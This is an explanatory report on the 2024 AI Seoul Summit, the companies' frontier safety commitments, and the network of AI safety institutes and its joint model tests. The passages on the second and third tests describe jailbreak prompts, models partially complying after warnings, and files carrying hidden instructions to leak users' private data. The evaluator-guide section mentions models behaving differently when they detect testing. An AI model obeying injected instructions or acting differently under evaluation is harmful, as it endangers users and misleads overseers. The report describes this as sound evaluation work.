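The Seoul list adds nothing to the White House list, and much of what it omits concerns bias, fairness and privacy. The omissions may simply result from condensing several pages into one sentence, but they also fit a document about severe risks.

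The numbered paragraphs are new, since none of the White House promises included a threshold or an undertaking to stop. The Seoul commitments also cover more models. Their definition of frontier AI includes models that match the most advanced ones, while the 2023 promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. The White House text was clearer about duration. The companies intended to keep those promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, while the Seoul commitments set no end date and did not mention regulation.

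Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments at their launch, and all seven signed the Seoul commitments too. Both Seoul hosts were among the 20 governments that the Biden administration had consulted on the White House commitments, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest in the series that Bengio's panel began, cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments which found that companies had kept some much better than others.

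### An invented example

Suppose a company worries that its new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. It cannot let people try this, so it chooses a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. It decides that the risk is intolerable if the model raises novices' success rate at this task by 10 percentage points or more.

The company then recruits 300 students with basic training in biology and divides them at random into three groups of 100. The first group may use only the internet, and 10 students succeed. The second also has the model without its safeguards, and 34 succeed. The third has the model with the safeguards that customers would encounter, and 14 succeed. The model's contribution, which researchers call uplift, is 24 percentage points without safeguards and 4 with them, and the company releases the model.

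| Step | What the commitments require | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| It sets the threshold at 10 points | A threshold that people can test, which the company should explain and illustrate (II) | The task, the figure, and whether to use a figure at all |
| It tests the model without safeguards and finds an uplift of 24 points | An assessment before deployment, and a check for a breach (I, II) | Who the novices are, how long they have, and whether outsiders take part |
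| It adds safeguards | An account of how it chooses and applies them (III) | Which safeguards to use |
| It tests again and finds an uplift of 4 points | A judgement that the remaining risk is below the threshold (IV) | How large the test is and how much certainty is enough |
| It releases the model | No deployment if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold (IV) | The final judgement |
| It publishes a summary | Openness, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets (VII) | What to leave out |

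The company has kept its promises, but the true uplift could still be above the threshold. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between 14% and 10% is √(0.14 × 0.86/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +13 points. If the company had tested 1,000 people in each group and found the same rates, the interval would have been about 1 to 7 points, entirely below the threshold. The commitments do not specify how certain a company has to be.

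The threshold matters even more. If the company had set it at 25 points instead of 10, the model would have passed without any safeguards.

The company could justify a threshold of 10 points by estimating the harm that much uplift would cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. Suppose the company guesses that two would-be attackers a year will use its model, that one in 50 of those who master the task would carry out an attack, and that an attack would kill 1,000 people. An uplift of 10 points then means 2 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 4 additional expected deaths a year. With 20 would-be attackers,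 it means 40. Either calculation would count as an explanation under paragraph II. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold for biological risks and concluded that there was too little evidence to defend any figure.

The answer also depends on how the company releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the relevant uplift is closer to 24 points than to 4. Under Paragraph I, a risk assessment should consider the context of deployment, which includes this case. The issue was a practical one for several signatories. In the statements that the UK government published with the commitments, the head of the Technology Innovation Institute said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models, and Meta's Nick Clegg praised his company's open-source model Llama 3.

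The companies have mostly defined their thresholds in words instead of numbers. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) quotes their biological thresholds. OpenAI's lower threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known threats. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft sorts models into four levels, from low to critical. The three companies could apply these tests to the results above and reach different conclusions, each consistent with its own framework.

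### Objections and replies

None of the company representatives whom the UK government quoted that day mentioned the promise to halt models that present extreme risks. They spoke of best practice, transparency and innovation, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science advances. Yoshua Bengio did single out the promise to halt such models, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was pleased that the companies had agreed to set "red lines". The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, hoped that the commitments would become best practice across the industry and that companies would work with AI safety institutes.

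Critics objected mainly to the lack of enforcement. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told TechRepublic that he had seen no mention of consequences. The US non-profit Center for AI Safety argued in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that companies could break such promises without serious repercussions, and that the profit motive can erode safety practices even when intentions are good. There was already some evidence for this. At Bletchley Park, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI safety institute test their models before release, but Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet provided access. When Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for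 themselves".

A reader who commented below the Center for AI Safety's article agreed that binding law would be much stronger, but thought it an oversimplification to say that companies could break their word without consequences. A company that abandons a public pledge looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own employees. It may also face legal claims if it used the pledge in its marketing or in statements to shareholders. And once a large company has set up teams and procedures, it finds them hard to dismantle. These consequences are real, but they arise only if outsiders can tell that a company has broken its promise, which is often difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found their commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them.

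The companies' freedom to choose thresholds drew equally strong criticism. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "problematic" that companies decide what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. Two other critics compared AI with medicines in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. One of them, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said nobody would ask pharmaceutical laboratories to write their own rules and then make those rules voluntary. Anterola and colleagues also argue that if one company adopts a weak threshold, its rivals come under pressure to match it.

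In the companies' defence, no government had a better threshold to give them in May 2024. Stein-Perlman thought it absolutely crucial where thresholds are set and whether mitigations are adequate, but he also thought this was hard to write into a general commitment. He called the text possibly the best one short of every company adopting the same specific policy. The next day, governments announced their own plan for thresholds, which could have answered the criticism if it had produced any. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define risk thresholds for the time being, though they thought regulators had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

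The commitments partly address the problem of commercial secrets, since companies should give trusted actors the details they keep from the public. This helps only if someone receives the information and has the expertise to use it. The independent reviews proposed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* would be more reliable, because a reviewer could read confidential documents and publish only a verdict. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

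Bengio welcomed the commitments as an important step but said they would obviously "have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Some people close to the companies agreed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and director of the Center for AI Safety, thought the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and IBM's Christina Montgomery spoke in favour of "effective regulation". However, Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop, who had dismissed the commitments as "empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *16 AI Companies Sign Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, told Computer Weekly that the technology needed to develop further before governments intervened.

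Supporters and critics disagreed about whether voluntary promises make laws easier or harder to pass. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a campaign group, saw self-regulation as a classic way for powerful industries to stave off binding rules. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute was less suspicious of the companies' motives, but he wanted governments, before negotiating any further, to give regulators the power to keep a product off the market, because in a voluntary system companies "can simply decide to walk away".

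## How was the network of AI safety institutes launched, and what has it done?

Leaders at the Seoul summit announced an ambition to build an international network on AI safety science. Ten members formally launched the Network in San Francisco six months later, and by late 2026 they had published three joint tests of AI models and one guide for evaluators. This work has shown that two competent teams can easily get different results from the same model. The Network has no power over the companies that develop the models.

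### A short annex to the Declaration

The ten countries and the European Union that endorsed the Seoul Declaration also agreed to its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its last paragraph expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The leaders did not name the partners, set a date, or provide a budget or secretariat.

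The governments also did not assign any tasks. They wrote that their steps towards a common scientific understanding "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources, so a government that did none of these would not have broken a commitment. Their praise for the institutes' work covered only "commercially and publicly available" systems, a limit much like the one in the Ministerial Statement.

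Others described the annex in stronger terms. The UK government said the annex had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", and the Atlantic Council (2024), a US think tank, wrote that it "establishes" one. In the Declaration, the leaders said only that they would "strive to promote cooperation" by "nurturing networks" between their institutions.

### Raimondo's announcement

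On the same day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans to work with a global network of institutes and other government-backed scientific offices. She planned to bring them together in the San Francisco area later that year, according to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of her department and housed the US AI Safety Institute.

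American accounts soon treated Commerce Secretary Raimondo's announcement as the network's launch. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) refers to her "announcement of the launch" in May, and TIME reported that she had announced the network's creation in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) credits her with launching the network but calls the Statement of Intent its founding document. Her announcement does not show who first had the idea for the network.

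The institutes had already begun to cooperate in pairs. CSIS lists a memorandum between the United States and Britain from April 2024, a US dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools, and British partnerships with Canada and France. CSIS saw the Network as the logical next step, since a larger group could divide the research and avoid duplicating it. South Korea, which announced its own institute only at the Seoul summit, was not a party to any of the listed agreements.

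### The founding meeting in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair. In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members said they were building on the Statement of Intent and described the Network as a forum for technical experts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, they chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They had yet to discuss how the Network would be governed and how often it would meet.

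Kenya was the only member that had not endorsed the Statement of Intent, while Germany and Italy had endorsed it but did not join. CSIS reported that an American announcement in September had settled the membership, but neither CSIS nor the Commerce Department explained the choice. The lack of a national institute cannot fully explain why Germany and Italy were left out, because CSIS did not count Kenya, France or Australia among the countries that had launched one or announced plans to. The EU represented Germany and Italy indirectly, but it also represented France, which had its own seat. Kenya was the only African member, and the group's stated aims of cultural and linguistic diversity may explain its inclusion, though this is a guess.

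The members also agreed that assessments of the risks of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These qualities describe a good assessment but do not determine whether a model passes it. The members did not try to define how much risk is too much, a question that ministers in Seoul had planned to work on before the Paris summit.

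South Korea's main contribution in San Francisco was a pledge of $1.8 million a year for four years, or $7.2 million in total, for research on detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video and text made by AI. The money was to go through its new AI safety institute's programme. The Commerce Department reported that governments and philanthropies had promised "more than $11 million". That total seems to count only the first year of the Korean pledge, because the listed sums add up to about $11.3 million with one year of Korean money and $16.7 million with all four. South Korea's pledge was the largest over its full term, although the United States promised more for the first year, $3.8 million, which also covered broader work on responsible AI in developing countries.

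### Three joint tests

The Network's members have tested models together three times. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. The table combines these records with details from the reports. The rows on models and languages leave out the cybersecurity parts of the second and third tests.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
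|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, and cybersecurity | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models, one large and closed, one smaller with public weights |
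| Languages | 14, in the multilingual part only | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu |
| Leaders | United States, Britain and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and Britain | Singapore and Britain |
| South Korea's recorded work | None | Checked and analysed the Korean results, and translated cybersecurity tests | Translated tasks, checked results, helped analyse the cybersecurity records and ran its own experiments |

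#### The first test

In the first exercise, a trial of the process, the three leading institutes gave the same model the same public tests and compared their scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

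The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had refined its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. None of the teams had made a mistake. This matters for the thresholds that companies and governments discussed in Seoul, because a limit of, say, 80 on such a test would mean little unless everyone also agreed how to run it.

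South Korea may have taken part in discussing the first test, but Adan and colleagues could not document a Korean role because the report mentions input from other members without naming them.

#### The second test

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when the user writes in a language other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated the prompts, Singapore ran them on two models, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the language then checked that model's judgments.

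Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In some languages, including Mandarin and Swahili, a model might warn the user that a request was harmful and then give part of the instructions anyway. In Korean, as in French, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid refusing outright, which Vij and colleagues attributed to politeness.

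Adan and colleagues report that the judging model disagreed with the human checkers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The human verdicts were not fully reliable either. Most languages had few checkers, and some of them changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The published results also came from a single run in each language.

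#### The third test

The members published the third exercise when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. It tested agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language on leaks and fraud. The tools were simulated so that no one could be harmed. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. In a third group, the request was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed, and a careful agent would ask for clarification or leave out the sensitive details.

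The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best result in any language was 57%, lower than the score for the weakest category in the second test. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, though they caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The low scores are also partly due to agents' inability to use the tools, which could make them fail a harmless task without doing anything dangerous. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures.

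In this exercise, South Korea ran models itself for the first time. Its institute varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each step, and found no significant difference in safety. It then compared six models of different sizes. Larger models generally passed more tasks, but one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The researchers could not establish why, though they suspected that the judging models might have mislabelled some results. In the main test, the same two judging models' labels differed from those of human checkers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judging model and the language, so mislabelling is a real possibility and the finding on size is tentative.

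#### Who did which work

In all three exercises, the leading institutes also ran the main tests and built the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues argue that this gave them authority that the other members lacked. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models, so money alone does not explain the division of work. South Korea moved from language work in the second exercise to its own experiments in the third, but it has never led an exercise. The reports may not mention all the work that each institute did.

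The third test was the first without the United States. Sources differ on Japan's role. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader, whereas Seah and colleagues say Singapore and Britain led its two parts. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

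### A name without "safety"

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not explain why the word "safety" was dropped, but Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States, the network's first chair, had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

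The British and American governments also described the Network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also wrote that CAISI had founded the Network in November 2024, without mentioning the Seoul summit.

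The members could still agree on methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which UK AISI published after the San Diego meeting, lists eight areas of consensus. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled which tests to prioritize when money is short, or how much to publish about dangerous capabilities.

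### The first guide for evaluators

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul alongside another research conference and completed its first guide. The guide is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models for governments or businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers.

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, guides evaluators through a test from its purpose to its final checks. Suppose a government agency wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions. The evaluator first defines that ability precisely and looks for a public test that measures it. The test should not be so easy that all the leading models get nearly full marks, and the model's training data should not include the answers.

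The evaluator then looks for the instructions and settings that bring out the model's real ability, a process called capability elicitation. Poor instructions could make a capable model look weak, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting them until the model does well on particular questions will get a score that is too high. The guide therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, the evaluator might use 4 for first experiments, 146 for adjusting the instructions and 50 for the final score, without looking at those 50 beforehand.

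This protects the result from one error but leaves a small final sample. If the model answers 35 of the 50 questions correctly, it scores 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 83%. The guide tells evaluators to report this kind of uncertainty. Its proportions are a rule of thumb, so an evaluator with many more questions could use a smaller share for adjustment.

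Before the full run, the evaluator should try a small one to catch faults. It should keep complete records, including the model version, the company that served the model, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades. Afterwards, the evaluator should read transcripts for signs of problems, such as a model finding the answers online or behaving differently because it detected that it was being tested. Much of this advice addresses problems the members met in their joint tests, though the guide also draws heavily on a draft NIST standard.

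The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guide leaves out, including tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people perform a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Evaluators would need these methods to assess the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul, from help with weapons to evading human oversight. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a more reliable score but no guidance on whether that score indicates danger.

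Individual members published shorter pieces alongside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions posts by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on testing whole AI systems, deciding what to publish and working with limited resources. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the EU's AI Office to the list. Neither list includes South Korea, although it was the host country.

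### What the Network can and cannot do

The Network can compare methods across countries and run tests in languages that a single institute would struggle to cover. The first exercise revealed a fault in Singapore's set-up that Singapore might not have noticed alone, and the later ones showed where automated judges fail. If regulators or customers come to rely on outside evaluations, shared methods will make the results easier to compare.

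The members never gave the Network authority to demand a model from a company, order it to fix a fault or delay a release. The models named in the first two tests all had public weights, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission to run them. The second and third reports do not disclose which model got which score. This suited exercises meant to improve methods, but customers cannot use the reports to choose a safer model, and no company faces embarrassment over a poor result.

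Some members have better access to developers on their own. The director of the US institute told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests. That access belonged to the US institute and depended on the companies' cooperation.

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). More than 100 researchers and other specialists responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They addressed these requests to the companies, which still decide whom to admit and on what terms. The Network's guide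 could help such evaluators with their methods, but it cannot give them access to the companies.

Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members seek agreement on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. That would have connected the summit's two main results. The members instead chose automated testing for their first guide. They plan to cover agents next, which would fill one of the guide's largest gaps.

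They had not published that further guidance by early December 2026, and there was no sign of another Network meeting since July. Adan and colleagues covered the joint tests published up to October 2026 and found no fourth exercise. Singapore ran a smaller follow-up with a partner on how agents leak data during routine work, which it described in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*.

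## Which outcomes were Korean initiatives?

South Korea widened the summit's agenda, got low-power AI chips into the Ministerial Statement, and organised its own forum and company pledge alongside the official sessions. It had less influence on the content of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which followed British policy and the companies' own practices. The idea for the Network seems to have come mainly from Britain and the United States. Some of these attributions are uncertain because the hosts did not publish drafts with the final texts.

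### How to tell who took the initiative

The best evidence of a Korean initiative would be a dated proposal or a first draft that identified its author. The British and South Korean governments did not name the drafters or say who had asked for which passage when they announced the texts. The closest thing to a public drafting record is a remark reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Park Sang-wook, Yoon's chief official for science and technology, told reporters on 20 May, the day before the leaders met, that the participating countries were still discussing the declaration's wording. The EU had received a version by 13 May, so these last talks were probably about details.

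Other evidence is indirect. If a government had pursued an idea before the summit and it then appeared in a summit text, that government may well have proposed it. This is more likely if few other governments were interested in the idea. A government can also contribute by recruiting signatories, but that is different from writing the text they sign.

The hosts' own claims of credit are the weakest evidence, since both wanted to look like leaders. The UK government reported that Donelan, at the close of the summit, spoke of a "Bletchley Effect" and said Britain would continue to play "the leading role". Lee hoped for a "Seoul Effect", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. An official who credits another country is more believable, although hosts also thank each other out of politeness.

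### Innovation and inclusivity

The Bletchley Park meeting had been about safety. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) told the other leaders that the Seoul summit would "expand the scope of our discussion" to innovation and inclusivity. He used "innovation" to mean free and open research, which he expected to drive economic growth and help with problems such as climate change. He used "inclusivity" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, wherever they live and whatever they earn.

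Both additions match earlier Korean policy. In the same speech, Yoon listed the five principles of his government's 2023 Digital Bill of Rights: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Safety and innovation reappeared in the Seoul Declaration. Inclusivity is close to fairness and solidarity, though it is not one of the five. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MSIT Digital Rights Charter*, the charter's 28 articles cover fair access to digital society and digital welfare, among other things. In a 2023 speech published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Yoon linked the charter to narrowing the digital divide between countries and mentioned a $30 million project for fair digital access in Southeast Asia.

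The Korean government intended the charter for a foreign audience from the start. Lee Jae-lim's *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* reported in October 2023 that officials would present it at a United Nations forum in Seoul, the AI Safety Summit and an OECD workshop. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, the Korean delegation also told other governments in bilateral meetings at Bletchley Park that it favoured minimal regulation to avoid holding back industry. The ministry added that Korea, as the next host, was already exploring additional agenda items.

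By the eve of the summit, Korean officials were describing the wider agenda as their own. Song Sang-hoon, a senior official at the science ministry, told The Asia Business Daily that Korea would go beyond safety and present the three goals to the international community. After the summit, the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, said that Korea had presented a "unified direction" for the many international initiatives on AI.

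These goals were not exclusively Korean. Britain had called its own AI policy "pro-innovation" before the first summit, and CSIS described the Bletchley Declaration as a commitment to safe, responsible and inclusive AI. Sunak also endorsed all three goals in a newspaper article he wrote with Yoon, so he evidently did not object to them. But the UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* emphasized one of them, saying that discussions would "focus on AI safety". No published document shows that Yoon's government asked London for the change, but the earlier charter and the officials' statements suggest that Korea most likely initiated it.

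The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported that Yoon's office called the Seoul Declaration the first agreement on AI among heads of government in the summit series, and the summit the only leaders' platform for discussing AI governance as a whole. The first claim holds only if the Bletchley Declaration was an agreement among ministers, as Yoon treated it, rather than among leaders, as CSIS did. The second is overstated, because G7 leaders had also discussed the Hiroshima AI Process at summit level, and Yoon himself had just cited that process.

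Korea's addition of innovation and inclusivity changed what governments discussed much more than what they promised to do. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) found that the two government texts contained little about next steps on these goals compared with the commitments on safety. Brookings thought this unsurprising, given how complex the subjects are. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) supports this finding. Ministers intended to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries, and agreed that people should share the benefits of AI equitably. They did not decide who would pay for any of this or how anyone would measure progress.

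### Low-power AI chips

The most distinctively Korean passage in the government texts is a brief reference to low-power chips. In paragraph 2.4 of the Ministerial Statement, ministers encouraged companies to develop and use resource-efficient AI, for example by "applying low-power AI chips" and running environmentally friendly data centres. Low-power chips do the same computation with less electricity, which matters because training and running large models uses a lot of it.

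Lee had been promoting this idea for months. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, he told delegates that low-power chips could reduce AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. His ministry reported that many responded with interest. He had researched such chips himself. In January 2024 he was advocating the K-Cloud Project, a government plan to develop Korean low-power AI chips, test them in data centres and then bring them to market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of Science and Technology*.

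On the day the leaders met, The Asia Business Daily's *Improving Power Efficiency is Key to Semiconductor Advancement* reported that the ministers' session on sustainable AI would include low-power chips. In his closing remarks the next day, Lee promised to share successful examples of such chips with other countries. Donelan did not mention chips in hers. Yonhap's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), carried by the Philippine News Agency, described the Ministerial Statement as including South Korea's vision for low-power chips, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also credited Korea. Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, raised the subject again at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*.

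Korea had a commercial interest in the passage. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both Korean, are among the world's largest makers of memory chips, and in May 2024 they were competing with the American company Micron to develop memory that uses less power. The K-Cloud Project was also meant to build on Korea's strength in memory. The concern about energy could still be sincere, and the ministers' wording does not favour any country's products. The signatories only "encourage efforts by companies", so a government with no chip industry could accept the passage as easily as Korea could.

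### The AI Global Forum

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs organised the AI Global Forum, which ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on 22 May at the same institute as the ministers' meeting. Senior participants held a round table in the morning, and experts met in the afternoon in sessions that the organisers streamed on YouTube. CSIS noted that the forum and the summit were technically separate conferences with mostly the same participants.

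In *Opening Remarks*, Cho (2024) described the forum as a place for businesses, academics and civil society as well as governments. He worried that competing initiatives would leave companies with a patchwork of rules and citizens unsure of their rights, and wanted participants to agree on common priorities. He presented the forum as a continuation of Yoon's call in Paris in June 2023 for global governance of digital technology. He also listed other meetings Korea had hosted or planned to host, including one on AI and democracy in March 2024 and one on military uses of AI in September. The AI Seoul Summit was therefore one of several attempts by Yoon's government to give Korea a larger role in making rules for technology.

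Cho thanked Britain for its "visionary leadership" in organising the Bletchley Park summit and leading global discussions on AI governance. This was partly a courtesy to Donelan's delegation, but Cho also divided the credit accurately by claiming the forum for Korea and crediting Britain with starting the summit series.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Fourteen technology companies announced a pledge at the forum. Six were Korean: Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research and the telecom companies KT and SK Telecom. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce joined from the United States, and Cohere from Canada. Eight of the fourteen had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before, and the other six were Adobe, Salesforce and four of the Korean companies. Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese and Emirati companies signed only the frontier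 commitments. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese participants signed a business statement at the forum, but no Chinese company is on the pledge's list.

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) follows the three goals of the Seoul Declaration. On safety, the companies promised internal policies for managing risk. Under these policies, they would look for weaknesses in their systems, take account of test results, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They would also consider outside evaluations, such as those by a home government's AI safety institute, "where appropriate".

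On innovation, the companies promised to keep investing in advanced models, which they would almost certainly have done anyway, and to work with small companies and startups. They said they could help through joint projects, innovation funds and technical advice, and also mentioned internships and links with universities.

The promises on inclusivity are the most ambitious. The companies pledged to help developing countries build and use AI, provide infrastructure to research laboratories and universities, and launch services for socially vulnerable people. They gave no amounts, and each company could decide what counted as a service for vulnerable people.

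The pledge is broader than the frontier commitments but requires less for any one model. The companies did not promise to set thresholds, halt development of a model that was too dangerous, or report on what they had done, and they set no deadline. Lee described the pledge as voluntary but overstated its commitment on watermarking. According to the Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024), he said the companies had agreed to measures for identifying AI-generated content with watermarks. In the text, they promised only to "work towards the development of methodologies where appropriate", with watermarking as an example.

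The official list of signatories shows one later addition, Cisco Systems, which joined on 13 August 2024. The companies had no reports to publish, so it would be hard to show that any later project with a startup or university resulted from the pledge.

Although the authorship of the text is not public, there is still strong evidence that the pledge was a Korean initiative. The companies made it at a Korean event, a Korean minister presented it, and Korean companies were the largest group after the Americans. The British government's announcement at the end of the summit described the other agreements in some detail but did not mention the pledge.

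### The company commitments

Both hosts claimed a part in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government announced that Britain and South Korea had "secured commitment" from the sixteen companies, while Lee said the companies had established the commitments together with both governments. Some signatories also credited the two hosts equally. Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, thanked them for their leadership in developing the framework.

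British officials sometimes left Korea out when discussing the commitments. A spokesperson for Donelan's department called them "evidence that the UK continues to drive forward the international conversation on AI safety", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The statement was self-promotional, but an earlier British document lends it some support.

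In October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine kinds of safety practice for AI developers. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how it will respond as its models become more dangerous. Most of the numbered promises made in Seoul have a counterpart in that document.

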